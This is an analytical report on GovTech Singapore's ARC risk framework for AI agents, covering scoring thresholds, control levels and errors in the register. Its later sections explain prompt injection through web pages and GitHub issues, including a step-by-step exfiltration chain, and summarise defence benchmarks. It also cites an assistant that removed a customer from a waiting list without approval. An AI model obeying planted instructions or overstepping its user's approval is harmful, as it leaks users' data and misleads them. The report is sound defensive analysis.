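The conservative, moderate, aggressive and product rules all keep the same six risks, because those six scored at least 4 on both scales. None of the other 29 scored above 3 on either scale, and none scored 3 on both. Only the sample threshold for a bank would change the result, by adding four risks with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 2, such as false entries in the knowledge base and early errors that later agents pass on.

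The scores matter more than the rule in this example, and at least one of them looks too low. The team gave the risk of the system offering unqualified medical or legal advice a 2 for impact and a 3 for likelihood. It explained that users could make harmful decisions based on the advice, but that the tool is for internal use. On GovTech's own scale, an impact of 2 means no harm to people. With an impact score of 3, the risk would have counted under the conservative and moderate rules but not the other two.

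The impact score of 5 for reliance on unreliable websites also looks too high. That level is for losses above $1 million or major irreversible harm, but the explanation mentions only inaccurate verdicts and the spread of misinformation. The team seems to have scored how badly each failure would undermine the purpose of a fact-checker, which is sensible to consider but differs from the resulting loss or harm.

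### Scores that already count the safeguards

A team can score a risk as it would be without safeguards, which risk managers call inherent risk, or as it is with existing safeguards in place. In the ARC Framework, the team scores risks, then chooses controls, then assesses the residual risk. This order suggests that the team should score inherent risk. But Khoo and colleagues count the organisation's general security, which is an existing safeguard, among the things that lower likelihood.

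Their scores for Researcher mix the two approaches. They give the risk of an untrusted or compromised language model 3 for impact and 1 for likelihood, because the system already uses verified models from trusted providers. The impact score meets the threshold for Researcher, so the team drops the risk only because of its likelihood score. Yet using only models from verified and trusted developers is one of the most binding controls in the register for this risk. The team therefore drops the risk because it has already adopted the control, and is then no longer required to keep the control in place.

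Khoo and colleagues give unsanitised inputs a likelihood of 1 because the system already uses delimiters, markers that separate the user's text from the developer's instructions. Delimiters are the register's main control for this risk. The result would be the same without them, since the risk scores only 2 for impact. By contrast, they score tools that don't check their inputs as though no controls were in place, giving them a likelihood of 5 because unprotected tools have proved easy to attack.

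The first approach causes trouble later. If a new developer moves Researcher to a cheaper model from an unknown source a year after approval, they break no rule, because the file lists the risk as not relevant and does not require a trusted model. The fact-checker's minimum score for deletion has the same weakness, because the register lists withholding write access as a control.

If teams scored risks as though no protections existed, not even passwords or locked doors, nearly every risk would look likely and the threshold would filter out very little. A workable compromise is to count the organisation's general security but ignore any safeguard that the register lists as a control for the risk being scored. A simpler alternative is to let teams score the system as it stands but require them to name each safeguard that lowered a score. Those safeguards then become required controls. Either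 approach would add some paperwork, mostly for protections the team has already built.

### What critics of risk matrices object to

A grid that combines impact and likelihood is known as a risk matrix, and people used such grids long before anyone applied them to AI agents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 paper, lists them among the common techniques in international risk management standards. The best-known criticism is Tony Cox's 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

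Cox's first complaint is poor resolution. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) reports Cox's finding that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. Such a matrix can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. On the ARC scale, losses of $1.1 million and $100 million both score 5.

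Multiplication makes this worse, because the scores only put risks in order. On GovTech's impact scale, a risk that scores 4 costs at least ten times as much as one that scores 2, not twice as much, because each step up from level 3 raises the dollar amounts tenfold. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that a combined score carries all the faults of the original scales into the final ranking, which people use to make decisions. Adding the scores would make more sense than multiplying them if each step in likelihood also stood for a fixed ratio, such as three times as likely, but GovTech's likelihood scale gives no such ratio.

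A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. A failure that would cost $2 million and has a 5% chance of happening in a year costs an average of $100,000 a year. With scores of 5 and 2, it does not count under the moderate rule. The $50,000 loss with a 30% chance does count, although it averages only $15,000 a year. No pair of minimum scores can avoid such cases, because risks with the same average cost lie along a curve, while the boundaries set by the minimums are straight lines.

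Mistakes of this kind are most common when severe failures are rare and frequent ones are mild. Eight to Late (2009) describes Cox's finding that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random in such cases, and adds that they are quite common. The fact-checker is the opposite case, since its worst risks are also its most likely ones. An agent that makes payments may be closer to Cox's case, with many small errors and a remote chance of an enormous transfer.

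Developers also have an incentive to score risks low, because under ARC, lowering one score from 3 to 2 may let them avoid building several controls. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* notes that people can easily estimate the final result while still choosing the individual scores. A central governance team that can't check every score should look first at the ones just below the threshold.

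Better descriptions of the scale levels don't fix the order in which a grid ranks risks, because that problem comes from the shape of the grid. They could still reduce much of the other trouble Cox describes, which may come from badly written scales. GovTech's impact scale, for example, gives dollar amounts, which is better than a bare list running from "minor" to "catastrophic".

### How consistently do people and models score?

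If two competent people score the same risk differently, whether it crosses the threshold for controls depends partly on who scored it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant, although none used the ARC scales.

For *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked 50 security and IT professionals to rate 18 short descriptions of a fictional partner company's security practices from 0 to 10. One description was that the company kept an inventory of about 85% of its software. The average rating was 3.60, with a standard deviation of 2.44. That standard deviation equals about one level on a five-point scale, which is enough to move many risks across a threshold.

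Ratings from the senior staff and specialists had almost the same standard deviation, 2.41, so inexperience doesn't explain the spread. But the participants gave a single rating for overall risk, without descriptions of each level like those GovTech provides, so ARC scores may vary less.

Pinto and colleagues also gave the descriptions to five language models from 2025. The models ranked the risks similarly to the professionals, with a correlation of 0.81, but their average rating was only 1.94. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but a fictional company has no true level of risk to compare against, and the professionals may have been too cautious. Even so, if an organisation sets a fixed threshold using scores from its own staff and then lets a model propose scores, as ARCvisor does, fewer risks could reach the threshold.

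*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a study of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, found closer agreement between human experts and models playing the part of experts. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts differed less from one another than the real ones did, possibly because they were less diverse. Getting the same score from a model five times is therefore little evidence that the score is right.

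People seem to disagree most in the middle of a scale, which is where ARC's thresholds lie. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, showing them one another's answers between rounds. The experts rated how vulnerable different groups are to 24 kinds of AI risk. They reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median rating of 5, "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. Part of the difference arises because consensus required more than 60% of the experts to choose the median, and a median of 5 already means that at least half chose 5. The gap is still large, and these experts had far more time and information than a developer filling in a form.

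For severity, by contrast, the experts' average scores clustered in the middle, but they disagreed sharply about the chance of a catastrophe. The results showed this disagreement because Saeri and colleagues had asked each expert to divide 100 points among five levels of severity. If each expert had given only one number, as ARC teams do, much of it would have stayed hidden. An ARC team could divide points in the same way for its few most serious risks.

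Precise descriptions help raters agree. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) measured how closely several language models agreed when judging the risk of medical answers, using Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Alpha ranged from 0.53 to 0.71 in four categories that the models could recognise from particular wording, such as dosage instructions, but was 0.31 and 0.19 in the two that required clinical judgment. Recognising a dosage in a text is much easier than predicting how often an agent will fail, so a more precise likelihood scale would probably help less than these figures suggest.

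Breaking a score into smaller questions doesn't remove disagreement either. Security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a score out of 10 from answers to a fixed set of questions. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) shows that interpreting one question differently can move the score by up to 1.4 points and change the severity level. But CVSS reviewers can at least see which answer they disagree about, whereas two people who rate an ARC risk's likelihood as 2 and 4 may not know why they differ.

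### Why use a coarse filter at all?

The main alternative is to estimate probabilities and losses directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) rightly argues that numbers make it easier to find the source of a disagreement and to learn from mistakes, since events can prove a figure wrong more easily than a word like "significantly". But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that data are sparse or absent, particularly for rare, severe failures, and that how well expert judgment can fill the gap has not been studied enough. A team with 28 risks to assess would mostly be guessing, and a guess of 3.5% can look more reliable than a score of 2 on a five-point scale.

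Foo and colleagues argue that thresholds let an organisation apply lighter oversight to systems with few capabilities or little impact and stricter controls to the rest, through a consistent, auditable process. An auditor can read the two scores and the sentence explaining them, and challenge any that look wrong, such as the fact-checker's score for medical advice. Cox's objections are weaker here than they would be if the organisation used the scores to divide up a budget, because ARC teams use them to decide whether a risk needs controls. An error therefore matters only if it moves a risk across the threshold.

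The filter is a reasonable way to remove obviously minor risks, provided that a low likelihood score alone can't remove a severe one. The conservative rule meets that condition, and the moderate rule would meet it for catastrophic risks if the extra clause were added. A second person should score risks near the threshold without seeing the first person's scores. If the two disagree, keeping a risk that doesn't need controls usually does less harm than dropping one that does.

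GovTech Singapore recommends trying the thresholds on two or three systems first and adjusting them if they miss critical risks or flag too many trivial ones. A trial on the fact-checker, however, would not help an organisation choose between the four rules, because all four keep the same six risks. A payment agent would be a better test, since its worst failures may also be its rarest.

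## Which controls make up the minimum set, and how strictly must they be met?

The minimum control set is the list of controls that a system must have. In the ARC Framework, developers build this set by looking up the controls for each risk that reaches the relevance threshold. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* recommends 88 controls for its 46 risks. Each control has a level, which determines how much freedom developers have in meeting it.

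### The three levels

Khoo and colleagues require developers to adopt Level 0 ("cardinal") controls unchanged. Developers should adopt Level 1 ("standard") controls or adapt them meaningfully. Level 2 ("best practice") controls are recommended for high-risk systems. GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* adds that nobody can waive a Level 0 control.

The register has controls at all three levels for the risk that a language model is too weak or unreliable for its job:

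- **Level 0:** log everything that goes into and comes out of the model, and review the logs regularly.
- **Level 1:** have a person approve high-impact actions before the agent takes them.
- **Level 2:** read the model's system card, the document in which its developer describes its abilities, limits and safety tests.

The register printed with the paper lists 47 controls at Level 0, 29 at Level 1 and 12 at Level 2. Nobody can waive the Level 0 controls, which make up more than half of the total, so there is less room for judgment than the word "cardinal" suggests.

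Some of the levels are also inconsistent. The register puts human approval of high-impact actions at Level 1 for risks that come from the language model. It puts a nearly identical control, human confirmation of high-impact or irreversible tool actions, at Level 0 for the risk that an agent picks the wrong tool. Both controls apply to deleting a customer database. A governance team should merge them and choose one level, or developers will reasonably pick the looser one.

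Level 2 is hard to apply because the ARC Framework scores individual risks but not whole systems, so developers can't tell whether their system is "high-risk". An organisation could settle this by classing a system as high-risk if any relevant risk has an impact score of 5.

### Comply or explain

GovTech Singapore recommends that governance teams take a "comply or explain" approach to the controls. A team either adopts a control or records why it has not, and a reviewer can then judge the reason. This works well for controls that don't apply to a particular agent. For example, Researcher takes no high-impact actions, so its developers could explain in one sentence why they left out the human approval control.

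"Comply or explain" is harder to reconcile with Level 0. GovTech recommends it without making an exception for Level 0, but if nobody can waive a control, an explanation for not having it should not be enough. One sensible reading is that a team can omit a Level 0 control with an explanation only if the system lacks the part that the control protects. For Level 1, the team would explain how its own version of the control deals with the same risk. For Level 2, a brief reason for declining the control would be enough.

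GovTech Singapore's guide for governance teams shows how two organisations might adapt the Level 1 control on human approval. A company that uses the messaging service Slack has a manager approve any transaction above $1,000 and any change to more than 100 records. Transactions above $10,000 go to a director, and actions below the manager's thresholds proceed automatically with a notification. A financial firm has both the originator and a supervisor approve every transaction. It also asks for confirmation by text message for transactions above $50,000 and keeps an audit trail that nobody can alter.

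Both versions meet the same control, but a $900 payment needs no approval at the first company and two approvals at the second. The organisation decides what "high-impact" means when it adapts the control, so a reviewer has to read the adapted version, not just check that it exists. The first version would also let an agent make ten $900 payments without approval, which a limit on the daily total would prevent.

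The same guide adapts the Level 0 control on logging. One organisation sends its logs to Amazon CloudWatch and keeps them for 90 days. A small organisation without a central logging system writes them to files, which its security team reviews by hand each week. "As it is" therefore can't cover every detail of how a team implements a control. It makes more sense to apply the phrase to the result, which here is a complete record that someone regularly reviews.

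### Do the levels follow the government's own catalogue?

The Singapore government has a separate catalogue of controls for its agencies and the companies that work with them. GovTech Singapore's *About Control Catalog*, which describes the February 2026 version, lists eight profiles for different kinds of system, including low-risk cloud systems, generative AI, high-impact digital services and "sandbox" systems, which are still at the trial stage. Each control is either a requirement or a guideline, and a control can be a requirement for a low-risk system but a guideline for a sandbox system.

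The catalogue has two categories, requirements and guidelines, while ARC has three levels. Level 0 roughly corresponds to a requirement and Level 2 to a guideline, but Level 1 has no counterpart. The catalogue's description does not mention ARC.

The catalogue uses a system's profile to determine how binding each control is, whereas ARC keeps each control's level the same for every system and uses risk scores to determine whether the control applies. The catalogue's approach is better for early trials because a team can treat some controls as guidelines while testing a prototype. An ARC team that finds a Level 0 control too strict for a prototype can avoid it only by giving the risk a lower score, which adds to the incentive to score risks low. An agency that used both schemes would have to work out for itself which controls correspond.

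### The control set for Researcher

Nine of the 28 risks listed for Researcher in the printed register meet the company's threshold of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, according to the scores in the paper's appendix.

The table below lists the controls for these nine risks, with their levels in brackets. The third column follows the register as printed. From the twelfth risk onwards, the register often lists the first control for a risk under the previous risk. This appears to be an error, and the fourth column corrects it.

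| Risk | Impact, likelihood | Controls as printed | Controls after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak or unreliable language model** | 4, 4 | Compare several models before deployment (0); log inputs and outputs (0); human approval (1); read the system card (2) | Same |
| **Tools that do not check inputs** | 4, 5 | Treat tool descriptions and outputs as untrusted (1) | Same |
| **Errors passed from agent to agent** | 4, 4 | Fixed formats for messages between agents (0); encrypt those messages (1) | Fixed formats for messages between agents (0) |
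| **Undesirable content** | 4, 4 | Decline requests for specialist advice (0) | Filter harmful output (1) |
| **Unqualified specialist advice** | 4, 4 | Decline requests for controversial content (0) | Decline requests for specialist advice (0) |
| **Controversial content** | 3, 4 | Remove personal information from output (0) | Decline requests for controversial content (0) |
| **Invented facts** | 4, 5 | Warn users (0); let users check answers against sources (1); decline requests for copyrighted content (0) | Warn users (0); let users check answers against sources (1); use methods that reduce invented facts (2) |
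| **Prompt injection through websites** | 4, 5 | Structured search services (0); guardrails on incoming text (0); prefer reliable domains (1) | Structured search services (0); guardrails on incoming text (0); filter web content (1) |
| **Unreliable websites** | 4, 5 | Limit computer use to trusted resources (1) | Prefer reliable domains (1) |

GovTech's other material supports the correction. The paper's main text pairs hostile websites with the three controls in the last column. The developer guide's fact-checking example pairs invented facts with methods to reduce them, and unreliable websites with a preference for reliable domains. *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, the company LatticeFlow's online copy of the December 2025 register, has the same faulty pairings as the paper, so the fault isn't just in the paper's layout.

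A team that followed the printed register would have 17 controls. Four of them belong to other risks, including a limit on computer use, which this agent isn't capable of. The team would also miss three controls it needs: the filter on harmful output, the methods that reduce invented facts and the filter on web content. The corrected set has 16 controls, with eight at Level 0, six at Level 1 and two at Level 2.

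One odd feature of the corrected set is that declining requests for specialist advice is a Level 0 control. Khoo and colleagues expect people to use Researcher for complex, specialised topics. If developers adopted the control unchanged, a broad filter could turn away many of users' medical, legal and financial questions. The developers would need to distinguish summaries of published research from personal advice, and that kind of adaptation belongs at Level 1.

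The other is that warning users about invented facts is at Level 0, while reducing them is only at Level 2. A developer could meet every binding control by adding a warning and links to sources, without making the reports more accurate. This is a poor result for an agent whose main job is giving people accurate information.

### Why the paper's totals do not match

According to the paper's main text, ten of Researcher's 38 applicable risks are relevant, and those ten call for 17 controls. The list of ten appears to come from the same longer draft as the 38, because it includes RISK-053 and RISK-054, which are not in the printed register. It also includes three risks that the printed register ties to choosing tools, using a computer and calling unfamiliar software interfaces, which are not among Researcher's capabilities.

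Two more of the ten, unsanitised inputs and limited monitoring, score too low in the appendix to count. Only the remaining three appear on both lists: a weak language model, prompt injection through websites, and unreliable websites.

The figure of 17 controls does match the printed register for the appendix's nine risks, so the paper seems to combine numbers from two versions of the register.

The version in the conference proceedings is harder to check. Khoo and colleagues repeat the figures of 38, ten and 17 in it, but leave out the appendices and refer readers to the website. The website's register also has 46 risks, so a reader who looks up the ten there will not find the last two.

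The appendix also mistakenly scores RISK-018 (missing decision traces) twice and never scores RISK-014 (agents reinforcing one another's errors in a loop). Both explanations for RISK-018 concern how easily someone can trace the system's decisions, so neither can be used as the missing score. A reader therefore can't tell from the example whether Researcher needs controls against feedback loops.

### Scores matter more than the threshold here

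GovTech's conservative and moderate rules keep the same nine risks as the company's own threshold. The aggressive rule drops only controversial content, because it requires an impact of at least 4. Changing the scores has a much larger effect:

| Threshold and scores | Risks that need controls | Controls in the corrected set |
|---|---|---|
| Company's threshold, scores as published | 9 | 16 |
| Conservative or moderate rule, scores as published | 9 | 16 |
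| Aggressive rule, scores as published | 8 | 15 |
| Company's threshold, with every likelihood of 4 lowered to 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Conservative rule, assuming throughout that users trust the reports | 11 | 20 |

The fourth row lowers five likelihood scores by one point, well within the range of ordinary disagreement between reviewers. This removes five of the nine risks and half of the controls. The company's threshold is especially sensitive to such changes because it requires a likelihood of 4. The moderate rule would still keep all nine risks.

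The last row corrects an inconsistency in the scores. Khoo and colleagues give a poorly aligned model an impact of only 2, because a person views and verifies Researcher's output. They give poisoned memory a 3 because users should check the results, but give unqualified advice a 4 because users are likely to trust what they read.

If users trust the reports, the first two risks could reasonably score 4 as well. The conservative rule would then require controls for both risks, however unlikely. A governance team would do better to find out what users do with the reports than to debate which threshold to adopt.

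### Does Level 0 still apply below the threshold?

Khoo and colleagues say that the risks from components and design establish "minimum hygiene standards" for all agentic systems. But they also say that only risks above the threshold require explicit mitigation, with no exception for baseline risks or Level 0 controls. These statements conflict when a baseline risk scores below the threshold, because the minimum standards apply to it but the threshold rule doesn't require mitigating it.

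For Researcher, only three of the 18 baseline risks reach the threshold. The printed register has 16 Level 0 controls for baseline risks, and three of these remain in Researcher's set: comparing models, logging, and using fixed formats for messages between agents. The 13 that drop out include using only models from trusted developers, getting the model's supplier to agree not to train on the organisation's data, and defining the agent's role clearly in its instructions.

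As the rule stands, every team must score the baseline risks, but a Level 0 control is required only if its risk passes the filter, so no baseline control is required for every system.

The filter is meant to spare simple systems from excessive paperwork, which is reasonable. But many baseline risks score low only because a safeguard is already in place, and the filter then makes that safeguard optional. It would be better to keep all 16 baseline controls for every system that has the relevant part, and filter only the controls that come with particular capabilities.

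Researcher's corrected set would grow from 16 controls to at most 29. Some of the added work is already done, because Researcher uses a trusted model and marks off the user's text from its instructions. Three of the added controls concern MCP servers, so they would apply only if Researcher used any.

### Vibe Coder

According to the main text, 25 of Vibe Coder's 48 applicable risks are relevant. With one exception, Khoo and colleagues do not list these 25 risks or publish their scores, so readers cannot derive Vibe Coder's control set as they can Researcher's. Khoo and colleagues say only that it contains many more controls.

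They say Vibe Coder has more relevant risks because it has more risks to begin with and because its company uses a lower threshold of 3 for both impact and likelihood. The lower threshold would make no difference to Researcher, which has nine relevant risks either way.

The one published score, for deleting files or database tables, doesn't show the effect of the lower threshold either. Khoo and colleagues give this risk 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so it would count under Researcher's threshold too. They also describe such failures as relatively rare and hard to reproduce, which fits a likelihood of 2 or 3 on GovTech's scale better than 4.

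The impact score is only 3 because Vibe Coder deploys apps only to a test environment. Under the aggressive rule, which GovTech suggests for internal tools and early-stage startups, this risk would not count. A startup with a coding agent could therefore follow the framework and have no required controls against deletion. If the startup later let the agent deploy to the live service, someone would have to remember to raise the impact score.

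Vibe Coder also shows how a Level 0 control can conflict with a product's purpose. If the risk of vulnerable or malicious code is relevant, developers must ensure that someone or something reviews all code the agent writes before it runs. Vibe Coder's users can't do this because they don't know how to program, and hiring programmers to read every line would remove much of the reason for having the agent.

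An automated review might satisfy the control, but the register lists automated code analysis as a separate Level 0 control, which suggests that this one requires something else. GovTech Singapore advises governance teams to state in each control who must do what, and by when. This control needs that detail before anyone can comply with it or check compliance.

### Why the number of controls says little about their strength

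IMDA distinguishes controls by how they work. A structural or rule-based control uses software with fixed logic, such as a read-only database account. A model-based control uses an AI model to judge text or actions, as many guardrails do. A prompt-layer control is an instruction to the agent's own model.

IMDA prefers structural controls over prompt instructions, especially for riskier actions. Instructions are vulnerable to prompt injection, and an agent may also forget them. Prompts also tend to vary between users, while an organisation can define a structural control once and enforce it for everyone. For example, if the steps of a procedure must happen in a certain order, developers can build that order into the software instead of asking the agent to follow it.

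The company Cyber Sierra took this approach with an agent that fills in security questionnaires. The agent made mistakes because it relied on expired documents. Its engineers recorded each document's version and expiry date and had software select only current documents for the agent to use, rather than telling the agent to ignore expired ones.

Structural controls need a rule that software can check, and some risks can't be captured by such a rule. Harmful content, for example, can take so many forms that a list of banned words would miss much of it and block harmless text. IMDA therefore considers model-based controls the most effective choice for risks like this. It advises adding more monitoring or human review where a control is less reliable.

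ARC's levels do not reflect these differences. Defining the agent's role in its prompt and using delimiters are both Level 0 controls. Delimiters depend on the model treating the marked text as data and, according to LatticeFlow's copy of the register, are not a complete defence. Giving each agent only the permissions it needs and withholding write access unless strictly necessary are Level 1 controls. Keeping personal and sensitive data away from agents that don't strictly require it is only at Level 2.

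The controls may be ordered this way because any team can write a role definition, whereas many agents need to change files or read personal records to do their work. If so, a control's level reflects how widely it can apply more than how well it works, and a team that meets every Level 0 control could still have weak protection.

Counting controls is also misleading because the register repeats some of them under different numbers. It has two entries for limiting simultaneous queries to external systems and two for alerts about system health. GovTech counts 88 controls in the register, while LatticeFlow counts 108, presumably because it counts a control again each time it appears under another risk.

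Controls may also fail together. Suppose two guardrails each miss 10% of prompt injection attacks. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. But if developers trained both on the same past attacks, they may miss the same new ones, and as many as 10% could get through. Blocking the agent from sending data to outside addresses would stop all of these attacks from leaking data by that route, even though it would count as only one control.

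A governance team can learn more by recording how each control works and whether anyone has tested it. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA recommends that the team attempt prohibited actions before deployment to confirm that the agent's restrictions stop them.

### Who accepts the risk that remains?

Some residual risk comes from weaknesses in the controls themselves. GovTech Singapore names other sources: combinations of capabilities, configuration mistakes, attackers who deceive staff, and dangers specific to a field such as medicine. The register may also include a new risk with no known effective control. The development team must then decide whether it can accept all of that risk.

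GovTech provides no standard template for this assessment because it depends heavily on the use case. Instead, GovTech suggests asking how harm could still occur despite the controls and what limits the controls have.

After its developers chose controls, the fact-checking system still had three main risks. Prompt injection could get past the guardrails, so they planned to monitor the system's activity for anomalies. False information could spread from one step to the next, so they planned to collect user feedback on it. The system might also mistake poor sources for authoritative ones, so they decided to start with small pilots in particular fields and have experts check the answers.

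In the risk assessment, the developers had scored the second of these, the risk that later agents trust an early mistake, at 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood, which was too low to require controls. It then reappeared as one of the system's three main residual risks. This suggests that a team assessing residual risks should also recheck the risks it filtered out, because those never received any required controls. For Researcher, this would mean checking 19 more risks, most of them briefly.

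The sources differ on who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. GovTech Singapore gives the decision to the team that builds the system. IMDA says the organisation should decide whether the risk is tolerable, and makes senior leaders responsible for permitted uses, risk management and escalation. Khoo and colleagues include a "sign-off workflow" among the framework's typical documents but do not say who signs.

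Developers understand the controls best, but they also want to launch the system, so they should not be the only ones to accept its risks. An organisation could adapt the arrangement IMDA describes at PwC Singapore for an agent that drafts reports. The use case owner is accountable for responsible use and human oversight, a technology risk team advises on controls, and the developers build and monitor the system. The use case owner would be a sensible person to accept the residual risk, after hearing from the risk team and the developers.

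More serious risks should need approval from someone more senior. The drug company MSD already does something similar based on autonomy. Its agents with little autonomy go through a light review, and those with more go to a higher level of the organisation. A company could use impact scores in the same way and have an executive sign for any residual risk with an impact of 5. The signed record should list the risks, the controls and the system version, so that a change to any of them prompts a new decision.

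## What controls does internet access call for?

An agent with internet access reads text that strangers wrote and sends requests to their computers. The text may be wrong, or someone may have written it to take over the agent. The requests may send private data to someone who should not have it, or change something on another organisation's system.

These dangers need different controls because each can occur without the others. A page that gives an outdated drug dosage can mislead Researcher without containing any instruction, so a filter that looks for attacks would let it through. An agent can also do harm in the outside world without being attacked. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, cites a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without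 the user's explicit approval and could not undo the removal.

### How a web page takes control of an agent

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide to the coding agent Codex, includes a worked example of prompt injection. A user asks Codex to fix an issue on GitHub. An issue is a bug report, and on most public projects anyone can write one. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Codex fetches the issue, and its text enters the model's input together with the user's request.
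2. In the issue, the attacker claims that a script causes an error, gives the command and asks for its output.
3. The model treats this as part of the job, since programmers often run a faulty script to see what goes wrong.
4. The model requests the command, and ordinary software runs it.
5. The command sends the latest commit, which is the most recent saved change to the code, to the attacker's server.

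OpenAI describes the leaked data as the commit message. The command as written would normally send the changed code as well.

Controls can break this chain at several points. A filter can flag the text before the model reads it, training can make the model less likely to obey it, and an approval rule can pause the command until it is approved. A network block stops the last step even if the earlier controls have failed.

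Researcher cannot run commands, but it could still leak data if it can open web addresses. A hostile page could contain instructions to open an address on the attacker's site with the user's question added to the end. If Researcher follows them, the attacker can read the question in the site's log of visits, and the request looks like ordinary reading to anyone watching. Many servers accept addresses several thousand characters long, which is enough for a password or a page of a confidential memo.

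### ARC's controls against hostile pages

The corrected register lists three ARC controls for prompt injection through websites: structured search services (Level 0), guardrails on incoming text (Level 0) and escape filtering of web content (Level 1).

The printed register puts escape filtering under the leakage of payment credentials, so a team whose agent makes no payments would never come across it. GovTech Singapore repeats this mistake on its website, where it lists a preference for reliable domains in place of escape filtering.

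A structured search service returns selected information in a fixed format. According to LatticeFlow, this reduces exposure to instructions embedded in a page's code. For example, an attacker can hide text from human readers by making it white on a white background, and a service that returns only a title and a short summary may leave that text out. But the summary is still text written by a stranger, and Researcher needs more than summaries to write a good report. If it gets the full text of each page from the search service, it complies with the control but receives most of the sentences it would get by scraping.

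Escape filtering removes or neutralises text that could confuse the model. It works best against exact strings. For example, if a developer marks the end of outside text with a special tag, an attacker can put the same tag in a web page so that whatever follows seems to come from the developer. Software can find and remove every copy of that tag, but it can't do the same for a request in ordinary English to run a script, because the request contains no forbidden characters and would be harmless in another context.

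GovTech Singapore offers the cruder option of having the fact-checking system accept only ASCII characters, the basic set used for English. This would remove the invisible characters that some attackers use to hide instructions. It would also make Chinese and Tamil sources unreadable, which is a serious loss for a fact-checker in Singapore.

Guardrails on incoming text are usually classifiers, models trained to recognise attacks. They miss some attacks and flag some harmless text. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages a month, of which ten are hostile, and its guardrail catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. The guardrail would stop nine attacks, miss one, and flag about 100 harmless pages. If staff had to review every flag, they would soon want to make the guardrail less sensitive.

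### Checking whether a source is right

Preferring reliable domains, ARC's Level 1 control for unreliable websites, does little against prompt injection, because trusted sites carry text from untrusted people. OpenAI's example involves a hostile issue posted on GitHub, a site most organisations would consider reputable. Product reviews, comments and forum posts present the same problem.

The preference is more useful against false information. GovTech Singapore suggests that the fact-checker favour government and university sites and well-known publishers. It also suggests checking some claims against more than one source, though the printed register does not list that control for this risk.

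Both measures have limits. A government page may be out of date, and a university domain may host a student's blog. Official sites are also poor sources for checking claims about the government itself. Cross-checking works only if the sources are independent, so ten news sites that copied one press release count as one source. Researcher could trace each claim to the earliest page it can find and show the user that page, although this would take more time and searches.

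An attacker can also use injection to make a report wrong. A company might plant instructions on its website for AI agents to describe its product as the safest on the market. If Researcher follows them, no data leaves and no outside system changes, so limits on outgoing traffic would not help. The defences are filtering incoming text, comparing it with other sources and having a reader check the citations.

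### How well do injection defences work?

AgentDojo (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is an early test environment for measuring whether agents follow instructions planted in the text their tools return. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, set in simulated email, banking, travel and office messaging. In each security test, a tool returns a planted instruction while the agent does a normal task, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Attacks worked against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate attack detector reduced this to 8%.

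Khoo and colleagues point out that benchmarks of this kind do not help developers find the full range of risks in their own application. The AgentDojo figures are also limited because the researchers did not adapt their attacks to each defence, whereas a real attacker can change an attack after seeing it fail.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), using attacks tuned to each defence. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

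An attacker who plants text on a web page usually can't see how a victim's agent responds, so real attacks may be less refined than these. But if the agent is a commercial product, the attacker can subscribe to it and practise. A supplier's claim that its guardrail blocks 99% of attacks therefore means little unless the testers were allowed to adapt their attacks.

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic tested a browser agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. Three months later, in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, against an attacker that adapted and combined known techniques. The tests differed, so the drop from 11.2% to about 1% is not an exact measure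 of progress, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5.

Anthropic considered 1% a meaningful risk. At that rate, an agent that faced 1,000 attacks of similar quality would obey about ten. None of these tests measures how many hostile pages an ordinary agent encounters, which an organisation would need to know to estimate its losses. The results justify putting a guardrail in front of the model, as ARC requires for Researcher, but they show that some attacks will get through it.

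### Designs that limit a successful attack

Other researchers assume that a hostile page will sometimes mislead the model, so they limit the actions that can follow. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads the outside text and extracts the values the program needs, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the values against security rules before each action.

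Suppose a user asks such an agent to find a supplier's opening hours online and email them to a colleague. A hostile page could supply false opening hours, but it could not add a step that forwards the user's inbox, because the program was complete before any model read the page. It also could not change the recipient, which came from the user.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. That is a modest drop for tasks the agent can plan in advance. The approach is harder to apply to fixing a GitHub issue, because the agent has to read the issue before it knows what to do. Someone also has to write the security rules, and rules that ask the user to confirm too many actions would again produce tired reviewers.

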